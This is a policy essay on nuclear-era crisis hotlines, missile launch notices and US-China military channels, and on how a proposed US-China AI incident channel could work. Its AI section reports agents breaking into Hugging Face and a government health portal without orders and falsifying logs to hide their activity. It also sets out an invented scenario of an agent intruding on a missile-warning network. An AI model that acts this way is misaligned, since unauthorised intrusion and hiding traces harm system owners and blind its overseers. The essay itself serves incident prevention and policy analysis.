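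The United States used the hotline again during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, according to War on the Rocks. But the Soviet ambassador used an ordinary telephone to read Henry Kissinger the most dangerous message of that war, a letter of 24 October in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to Egypt without the Americans. American officials raised their forces to DEFCON 3, the middle step of a five-step alert scale, without telling Moscow why. They wanted the Soviet leadership to notice and worry. A hotline does little to prevent a misunderstanding when the sender is trying to cause alarm.

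### What the nuclear risk reduction centres send

A nuclear risk reduction centre is a round-the-clock government office that exchanges notices with its foreign counterpart as agreements require. Washington and Moscow agreed on 15 September 1987 to set up one each, the American centre in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had proposed the idea, also wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower, strictly nuclear role.

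The two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year and later handled more than 25,000 under New START. Most were routine, such as notices that a missile had moved or an inspection was due. Staff test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. By 2023 the American centre was serving 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners.

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, and her co-author believe the centres have reduced the risk of miscalculation. They concede that message counts do not prove this and that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Their best example is from 11 September 2001, when a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon and cut its military link with Moscow just as American forces were going to DEFCON 3. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the State Department's centre tell its Russian counterpart about the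 alert. The message, which *Time* also quotes, added: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* calls the alert of September 11, 2001 the highest level, but the message sent to Russia specifies DEFCON 3, two steps below the highest. The United States had also gone to DEFCON 3 in 1973, but without sending an explanation. The 2001 message may not have changed Russian behaviour, since the attacks were on television everywhere. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later recalled that when she told Vladimir Putin about the alert by telephone, he said he already knew. Still, the message took very little effort to send, and with less television coverage it might have been the only explanation available.

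On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent Moscow a warning about cyber activity aimed at American election systems. According to NBC News, the administration said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. War on the Rocks says the warning went over the hotline, and NBC calls the link the "Red Phone". But Lawfare, CyberScoop and NBC all identify it as the link between the risk reduction centres, which NBC says carries emails and attachments. The centres had been exchanging notices about cyber incidents since 2013, so the subject was within their remit.

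An American official said that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Russia's reply was noncommittal. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". But Washington had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, more than three weeks before the message, and either step could have had that effect. The warning also came after months of leaks of stolen documents. It carried more weight because such messages were rare, an advantage officials would lose if they often used the line for complaints.

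The link stayed in use after relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891, close to the levels of earlier years. Those exchanges stopped after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and American officials told Time that they expected total Russian traffic to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. But the regular test messages and missile launch notices continued.

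### One launch notice from start to finish

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange these launch notices in the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 and published in full by the U.S. State Department. The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), including tests that stay inside a country's own territory.

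Suppose the Russian navy plans to fire a missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea at a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula on 10 March. The notice would go through these stages:

1. **Drafting:** Russian officers fill in a standard form with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine they can name only the sea, so "Barents Sea" is enough and the vessel's position stays secret. They give coordinates for the impact area, which can be as large as they like.
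2. **Sending:** The Russian centre transmits the form to Washington at least 24 hours ahead, so by 9 March.
3. **Translating:** An American watch officer who knows Russian puts it into English and sends it to the agencies that need it. According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the officer telephones military and intelligence agencies first if a message is urgent.
4. **Waiting:** The notice is valid for four days, from 10 to 13 March. Russia can postpone the launch within that period, or cancel it, without sending another message.
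5. **Comparing:** On 11 March a satellite detects a hot plume over the Barents Sea, and radars begin to track a missile.

Neither government publishes the instructions its radar crews follow at the last stage, but comparing a launch with its notice is simple. An operator can check whether the missile came from the announced area on one of the announced days. Once the engines burn out, a computer can project the missile's path and show whether it will land in the announced zone. A single missile heading for Kamchatka passes both checks, and the operator can report it as the expected test. If several missiles appear, or if the path leads towards Alaska, the crew should treat the launch as unexplained.

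A launch notice can work between countries that distrust each other because the receiving country can check it against the missile's path. If an attacker announced a test as cover for a strike, the path would reveal the deception within minutes. Notices also spare warning crews from puzzling over every routine test.

The 1988 agreement closed gaps in earlier ones. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce only launches that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required warnings to sailors and pilots about hazards on the high seas, but these warnings can close an area without giving the reason. Notices under the 1988 agreement still omit the hour of launch, the type of missile and the number of warheads. The agreement has no end date, and a party must give 12 months' written notice before leaving.

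### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket. Its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, and Russian radar crews raised the alarm. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to authorise a launch.

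Norwegian scientists had followed the established procedure and told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry or the people watching the radars.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. That may overstate the danger, because Yeltsin publicised the episode himself while he was under pressure over the war in Chechnya, and the rocket was soon clearly heading away from Russia. More convincingly, they argue that the notice would have reached the right people through the Russian risk reduction centre, which is part of the defence ministry. But no rule required Norway to use that route in 1995, because it was not a party to the 1988 agreement, which in any case covered only ICBMs and SLBMs, not research rockets. Even if the notice had reached the defence ministry,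 an officer would still have had to pass it to the radar crew.

### Whether incidents at sea fell

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed one another at close range, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. The two navies also met every year to review complaints.

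American naval officials reported more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The fall is encouraging because the Soviet navy was larger and ranged more widely by then, which gave the two fleets more chances to collide. But the figures come from one side and depend on what its officers considered serious. Both navies negotiated the agreement because they had grown tired of the risk, so they might have behaved more carefully even without it.

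The agreement did not prevent every collision. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine hit the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected Washington's claim that the American ships had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Rules for careful sailing reduce accidents, but captains ordered to contest another navy's presence will still do so.

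### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It gives their officers a regular forum for discussing safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, does not contain detailed rules for captains. In 2014 and 2015 the two countries added non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. They set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008.

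The first serious test of these arrangements came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission. American diplomats and officers telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours, but nobody would speak to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

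In August 2022 China cut off military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. It cancelled calls between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy and the maritime safety meetings. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

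Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels in November 2023. Their top officers spoke that December, defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, and the maritime group met again in April. In September 2024, Bloomberg's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024) described the links between the two armed forces as recovering.

Both main working groups met in November 2026. According to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, its second session of the year after Hawaii in May. Officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. According to Arab News (2026), the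 Chinese navy called the exchange "candid, practical and constructive".

These Chinese accounts don't include the number of unsafe encounters or what either side agreed to change. The meetings are still useful because officers who have met are easier to reach and a yearly review gives both navies a reason to keep records. But the two militaries held them when relations were the best they had been in years. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting under their agreement after the invasion of Afghanistan, whereas China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, when it was most worried about Taiwan.

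### China's notices before its Pacific tests

China and Russia have had a launch notification agreement since 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. Like the 1988 agreement, it sets a standard of 24 hours' notice, according to Liang (2026) in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. China has refused a similar agreement with the United States and remains outside the Hague Code of Conduct, which the United States, Britain and France have urged it to join since 2009. Its notices before the 2024 and 2026 Pacific tests were therefore voluntary.

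The first test took place on 25 September 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch* identified the missile from photographs as a DF-31AG, and several other analysts agreed. The Pentagon's 2025 report called it a DF-31B, a version not previously confirmed to exist under that name, and the Federation has since accepted this. The Pentagon is probably right, since it had better data than photographs. Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*, reports that the United States sent an aircraft to record the flight. ECFR wrongly describes the test as a submarine launch, but the missile was launched from land.

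Accounts also differ on how much notice China gave. The Asia Society says about 24 hours, while Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, say less than 24. Both could be true if Beijing sent the message 23 hours ahead. Both accounts also list Japan among the countries that China told, but Japan's government, which is better placed to know, denied having received any notice, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar (2024).

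Navigation warnings may explain the confusion. SatTrackCam (2024), a satellite-tracking blog, found that China had issued them two days before the launch for the areas where missile parts would fall. Such warnings mark areas for ships to avoid but don't notify governments that a missile is coming. France received a proper notice, but the president of French Polynesia complained that nobody had told his islands the missile was heading towards their waters. As with the Norwegian rocket, a message to a national capital did not reach everyone with a reason to know.

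China carried out the second test at 12:01 p.m. Beijing time on 6 July 2026, from a submarine in the South China Sea. The missile flew about 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific. A senior Taiwanese intelligence official identified it as a JL-2, which China has deployed for a decade. A Chinese military expert quoted in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) thought it was the type shown at the September 2025 parade, which Rodgers and colleagues identify as the newer JL-3. The type remains unconfirmed. Either missile could have flown that far, and the photographs cannot distinguish them because the two have the same shape and the pictures show nothing to measure them against.

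Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) reported that China had notified "relevant countries in advance". *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026) quotes the State Department's complaint that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details. The two statements are compatible, since a few hours is still advance notice. New Zealand and Japan also had only hours. Australia had about 23 hours' notice, according to Rodgers and colleagues, who suggest that other countries near the landing zone may have had as long.

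| | 1988 US-Soviet agreement | China's test, September 2024 | China's test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or actual notice | At least 24 hours | About 24 hours or slightly less | Hours for most, about 23 for Australia |
| Who receives it | The other party | United States, Australia, France, New Zealand | United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, perhaps others |
| Is notice compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
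| Tests inside the country's own territory | Covered | No general practice of notice | No general practice of notice |

Governments disagree about how much notice of a missile launch is normal. Rodgers and colleagues say that the Hague Code requires 24 hours. Liang says that the code sets no deadline, although members have privately recommended one. According to the trade site Naval Technology, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described 48 hours as standard procedure. On 11 August 2026 the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry. Beijing dismissed the statement as "politically motivated", according to OODA Loop. That is a weak reply to the request itself, because China has already accepted 24 hours in its agreement with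 Russia.

The 2026 notice was worse for the United States than the one two years earlier, when the Pentagon publicly praised China for giving warning. China might have wanted to give American forces less time to move sensors into place. If so, it failed. *China's Full-Range SLBM Test in the Pacific* (2026), published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, reports that an American tracking aircraft was again in the region. Chinese commanders may also have kept the timing secret until late, or Beijing may have wanted to show displeasure. Outsiders can't tell from a voluntary notice which explanation is right, and a government can send a political signal by changing the notice it gives.

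Both notices also concerned exceptional launches. Liang reports that China often tests missiles towards its western deserts without notice. Kuramitsu cites a Pentagon count of roughly 135 Chinese ballistic missile tests in 2021. Most were probably of shorter-range missiles that the 1988 agreement does not cover, but an agreement on similar terms would require China to announce every ICBM test, including salvoes like the one in December 2024. The State Department has asked for more than the 1988 terms. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) quotes its request for a "regularized notification arrangement" that would include space launches.

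### Why a line goes unanswered

An officer who answers a crisis call needs authority to speak, and in China that authority belongs to the Communist Party leadership and its Central Military Commission. An officer who answers before the leaders have settled on a position risks contradicting it, so the safest choice is not to answer. This helps explain the delay in 2001, since Chinese leaders had to establish what had happened before anyone could speak for them. Similarly, Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as "not at all accustomed" to routine communications that senior officials do not constantly oversee.

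Leaders may also refuse because answering would seem to excuse what the other side did. If Chinese officers had discussed the 2001 collision as a shared safety problem, they might have seemed to accept American surveillance flights near their coast. The ministry's complaint about the atmosphere in 2023 suggests a similar concern and fits Beijing's wider suspicion of American safety proposals. In 2022 the refusal was plainly a punishment. A government loses little by cancelling a meeting to show anger, particularly if the other government is known to value the meeting more.

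Better telephone equipment would not solve these problems, but negotiators can design a channel that requires less of the person receiving the message. Launch notices avoid the problem of authority because the two governments approve their form and wording once, in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "preauthorized", so no senior official has to get on the phone each time. A watch officer in Beijing could receive a notice and pass it on without expressing any view.

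Many useful messages also need no reply. Washington's message of 11 September 2001 told Moscow what it needed to know, whether or not anyone there answered. For an incident involving both sides, such as a collision, the two governments could agree that acknowledging a message confirms only that it arrived and implies nothing about fault. Chinese officers could then confirm receipt while their leaders were still deciding what to say. This would reduce Beijing's fear that replying might seem to excuse the other side, though it would not help if Beijing intended its silence as a signal.

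Frequent use also helps, because staff who exchange test messages every two hours know within hours if the link has failed and are already at their desks when something urgent arrives. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend a special format for crisis messages, which the system would flag at once so that the receiving government began urgent consultations. They also suggest exercises, which would show whether a message gets beyond the office that receives it, as the Norwegian notice failed to do.

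ECFR proposes that China set up a risk reduction centre. The experience of 1995 is a reason to place it under the Central Military Commission, close to the warning crews, with a standing instruction to forward launch notices to them immediately. A centre in the foreign ministry would be easier for American diplomats to deal with but further from the crews who need the notices. China could build on the launch notices it already exchanges with Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that Moscow and Beijing show their notification forms to the other recognised nuclear states as a possible template.

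Routine channels seem harder to cut off for political reasons than meetings between senior officers, since Russia kept sending launch notices after 2022. Withholding a notice draws less attention than a defence minister's refusal to take a call, and mostly inconveniences the other side's warning crews. The comparison with China is imperfect, because the Russian notices rest on a binding agreement and more than three decades of practice. Moscow also stopped the much larger flow of New START messages when it wanted to put pressure on Washington. China might do the same with launch notices during a dispute over Taiwan, but under terms like those of the 1988 agreement it would have to give a year's warning before withdrawing or openly break the agreement.

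## What an AI incident channel would have to do

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 would be harder to make work than a system for missile launch notices. A missile test has a planned date and a path that radars can follow. When an AI system breaks into a foreign network, the country it came from may not know about the intrusion, and the country under attack may not be able to tell whether anyone ordered it.

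### Intrusions that nobody ordered

American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes that such a system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. In each case, technicians in the country under attack might see only an intrusion from their rival's territory.

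The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they plan to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. Outside a crisis, engineers could investigate an intrusion before anyone considered a military response. The same intrusion would be much more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan if it cut off a warning radar, because officers might take it as preparation for a strike.

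Automated defences could also start a confrontation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes how one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Security experts consulted by Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because governments know the risks of attacking the United States directly.

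AI agents have already broken into computer systems, apparently without orders, though no one has reported such an intrusion into a nuclear system. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. They ran on OpenAI models, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No public account suggests that anyone at OpenAI ordered either intrusion. These cases are weak evidence that an agent could reach a warning system, because militaries usually keep command networks apart from the public internet. They are better evidence that a developer may be slow to discover what its agents have done. The attack on Hugging Face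 ended on 13 July and the platform disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report of August 2026.

### What the Track 2 participants proposed

The most detailed proposals for nuclear command came from a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts meet without representing their governments and often brief officials afterwards. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the dialogue since October 2019. CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, where they tried to clarify what "loss of control" of an AI system means. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

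Sisson and Jiang, who both take part in the group, published their recommendations two weeks before the September summit. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the recommendations as an American and a Chinese perspective, so they are two people's views, not a joint statement by the group.

| Recommendation | Who made it | Does it concern nuclear command? |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure | Sisson | Yes |
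| AI may not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons | Jiang | Yes |
| AI may not attack nuclear command systems autonomously | Jiang | Yes |
| Protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems | Jiang | No |
| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang | Yes, among other military uses |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Yes, if an incident affects NC3 |

Only the ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons repeats the Lima statement. The two rules on cyberattacks address a danger that Biden and Xi did not, but they still allow a human to order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also contributed to the dialogue, would forbid that too. Responding to Sisson's earlier essay, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he proposes that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's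 NC3 at all.

Kahl's version is better for crisis stability, because an officer who has lost contact with a warning radar gains little from learning that a human approved the attack. But it would be harder for either military to accept and would not address conventional hacking. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

### Which events should trigger a notice

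Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one country tells the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as a hospital that stops working after an AI system accidentally attacks its computers.

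*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines an AI incident more fully as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate, and would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

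Triolo's threshold would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might produce many trivial notices. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices but could miss a nuclear incident, because an AI agent inside a warning network might frighten a government before it had damaged anything. Interference with nuclear command therefore needs its own trigger, regardless of how much harm it has caused.

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents already has suitable wording, and Ruhl (2024) recommends it as a model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if it sees signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty to notify therefore falls on the country that suffers the interference, even if it does not know the cause.

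Bessent has described a narrower channel. Each country would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the official text of his November speech, quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If that is all it does, the channel would not have helped in a case like Hugging Face's until the developer discovered that its agents were responsible. It would work better if the country under attack could also use it to ask about the attack. Bessent's description also leaves out a case that Ruhl raises, in which China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is trying to reach critical infrastructure.

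### Who reports to the government at home

Governments can only tell each other about AI incidents they know about. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 article, that no US federal law specifically requires such reports. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September, but it doesn't require them to report incidents to a regulator, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

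Two efforts could fill the gap. Lee and Hedlin report that the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive reports, but others would have to make its recommendations enforceable. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed both reporting of serious failures and a secure crisis channel with China, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*.

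China's government has more power over its companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin point out that several ministries share responsibility and that China has no central body for AI safety. The American testing centre, in the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. So neither country has an obvious office that could quickly establish what a runaway agent had done.

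*Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group in California, describes adapting the warning methods of intelligence agencies to look for early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The institute's staff presented the method in Shanghai and Beijing. Such signs would be most useful if companies had agreed beforehand which ones to report, since an engineer who sees one agent behaving oddly has little reason to think of nuclear command.

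Elmgren and Koh would set up the channel without waiting for better domestic reporting, because negotiations take time and AI is advancing quickly. They are right about the telephone line and the forms. But until companies are required to report incidents, an American official who receives an urgent question from Beijing may have to call the laboratories and rely on their goodwill.

### Who answers, and how quickly

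Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical help from the Commerce Department's testing centre, and that the Chinese foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration. They prefer civilian offices because they think political disputes are more likely to disrupt military ones. Jiang wants a military hotline. The historical evidence does not settle which would work better, since Chinese officials have left calls unanswered on both the presidential and the defence lines.

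A civilian office makes sense for most incidents, because the developers are companies and the technical questions concern software. But a civilian office is risky for incidents involving nuclear command unless it can reach the warning crews at once. Elmgren and Koh note that the State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre has a diplomat as director and a serving military officer, usually from the Air Force, as deputy director. An AI centre in each capital could similarly combine civilian and military staff by having a military officer on every shift.

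China's foreign ministry is better suited to an AI incident channel than it may appear. AsiaOne reports that the ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, and Elmgren and Koh identify Sun Xiaobo, who led China's side in the 2023 nuclear talks, as the ministry's coordinator for AI. In Washington, several departments share these responsibilities.

The existing lines are slow. Elmgren and Koh say a call on the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials also tend to wait for their leaders to decide on a response, which Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says "may take days if not longer". An AI channel would be useless in a nuclear emergency if every message had to wait for that decision.

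Washington and Beijing could avoid the delay by approving the wording in advance, as Washington and Moscow do for launch notices. After a watch officer had confirmed receipt, the first substantive message could contain only:

- the time of the incident and the network addresses involved
- whether the sender believes it was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation
- whether the activity has stopped
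- a technical contact who can answer questions

Jiang suggests the three descriptions in the second item. "Under investigation" may be the most useful of them, because an official can say it truthfully before knowing the cause. The sender would not have to reveal how the model works or how it escaped. Kahl adds that, to guard against convincing forgeries, both sides should agree how to check that a text or voice message is genuine and promise never to fake one.

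Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The simplest method would be to flag the message. The officer who received it would send it to the military command centre and the leader's duty staff at the same time, without waiting for the technical office to assess it. Flags would have to be rare, or leaders' staff would learn to ignore them.

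### An invented case, minute by minute

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war. The following scenario is invented. During a tense week over Taiwan, before any fighting, an American company is testing an AI agent. Without the company's knowledge, the agent gets into a network that carries data from a Chinese missile warning radar.

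| Minute | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar data stop reaching the Chinese command centre. | The same. |
| 5 | Technicians find an intruder that seems to come from the United States. | The same. |
| 8 | Officers warn the leadership that American forces may be blinding the radar before a strike. | They give the same warning, and the Chinese watch office sends Washington a flagged question with the network addresses. |
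| 10 | Officials debate whether to telephone Washington. | An American officer confirms receipt and calls the military command centre and the AI companies. |
| 15 | Chinese commanders order mobile missiles out of their bases. | Chinese commanders raise the alert level but hold the missiles in their bases while they wait. |
| 20 | The missiles begin to move. | Washington replies that it did not order the intrusion and is looking for the source. |
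| 30 | American satellites detect the movement. Washington does not know the reason and raises its own alert level. | The company recognises the addresses and stops its agent. Washington tells Beijing. |
| 35 | Each side studies the other's preparations. | Radar data return, and Chinese technicians see that the intruder has gone. |
| 60 | The company finds the problem by itself and stops the agent, but both forces are now on alert. | Chinese commanders begin to lower the alert level. |

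Most of the benefit comes between minutes 8 and 20, before anyone knows the cause. An open question and a prompt acknowledgement give Chinese commanders a reason to wait, and the addresses in the question help the company find its agent half an hour sooner. If a satellite had also reported an incoming missile at minute 5, the final explanation would probably have come too late, since an intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive. The channel is much better at keeping an alert from escalating than at stopping a launch decision already under way.

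The invented company is also fast. If it took a week, as OpenAI did, Beijing would have to rely on the message from minute 20 for days. The right-hand column also assumes that China's leaders would let a watch officer ask the question.

### Whether a state could pass off an attack as an accident

A government that had deliberately attacked a warning network could use the channel to call the attack an accident and delay the response. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who also responded to Sisson's essay, says crisis channels should include technical ways to tell real failures from hostile acts. He does not explain how these would work, and the same software can do the same damage whether or not someone ordered it.

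Any government can already lie by telephone or at a press conference that a deliberate intrusion was an accident. A formal notice may make the lie more persuasive, but the government sending it also admits that the intrusion came from its own territory, which gives up the denial that attackers in cyberspace usually rely on. The other government can then demand that it stop the intrusion.

Whether an intrusion stops after a government reports it as an AI accident is better evidence than the report itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officers think an accident and an ordered attack equally likely. A government would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, and would falsely report one 60 per cent of the time after ordering an attack. The report alone raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that the intrusion stops within minutes of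 the report in 80 per cent of accidents but in 10 per cent of attacks, because an attacker preparing a strike needs the radar to stay blind. Once the officers see it stop, the chance of an accident rises to about 92 per cent.

This reasoning works less well for espionage, because a spy who already has the files loses little by leaving. A government might therefore use accident reports as cover for spying. That would do harm, but much less than mistaking an accident for the start of a nuclear war. After receiving a report, Beijing or Washington could also keep its forces on alert, take its time investigating and retaliate later, since it would not have to believe the explanation it was given.

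### What a notice would reveal

Companies and governments that used an incident channel would be admitting failures to their main competitor. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, favours talks partly because Washington can learn from them what Beijing is doing. Quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she asks how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to disclose little.

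Chris McGuire, who first proposed the American human control pledge, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

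The short message suggested above would tell a rival that something had escaped but not how to build or defeat it, which would limit the damage from disclosure. The country under attack has a harder choice, because a flagged question about certain addresses would reveal that they matter to its nuclear forces. It could describe the affected system only as critical and keep the flag for cases in which it feared a military attack, which would be a greater danger than losing the secret.

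### Whether either side could check the other's account

The recipient of a notice can check a few facts, such as whether the intrusion stopped at the stated time, but cannot see who gave orders inside a foreign laboratory or military unit. Even an honest company could pass on a false account if it relied on its own records, because agents can falsify logs, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

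A later review could help with this, although it would come too late for the crisis itself. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS proposal, would have the two countries meet after an incident to examine what happened, as part of a standing dialogue structured like their maritime safety talks. They would also use the dialogue to agree on definitions, set notification procedures and exchange routine information. Officers could then judge how far to trust a sender's first account of a new incident by how well its earlier ones had matched what both sides later found.

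Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. That would prevent notices from becoming accusations, but in the nuclear case the recipient wants to know who was responsible. The sender should at least be able to state that no government body ordered the intrusion, and to correct the statement if it proves wrong.

### What the two governments have not disclosed

By early December 2026, neither government had published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the name of the office that would respond. They also had not said whether the channel would cover military AI or interference with nuclear command, or whether staff had sent a test message. Bessent's description suggests that the channel would carry notices about commercial models, but it does not exclude military ones.

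It is unclear how far Beijing considers itself committed to the channel. The channel appears in the American readout of the September summit, while the Chinese readout, as War on the Rocks quotes it, refers to continuing dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its "misuse and abuse".

Outside experts mostly hoped for a small start. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought practical cooperation could exist alongside competition. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis, calls in its title for "a habit of talking". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that the easiest thing to achieve was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The two governments could go a little further by exchanging the names of their watch offices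 and sending a daily test message. Neither step would disclose anything about either country's AI.
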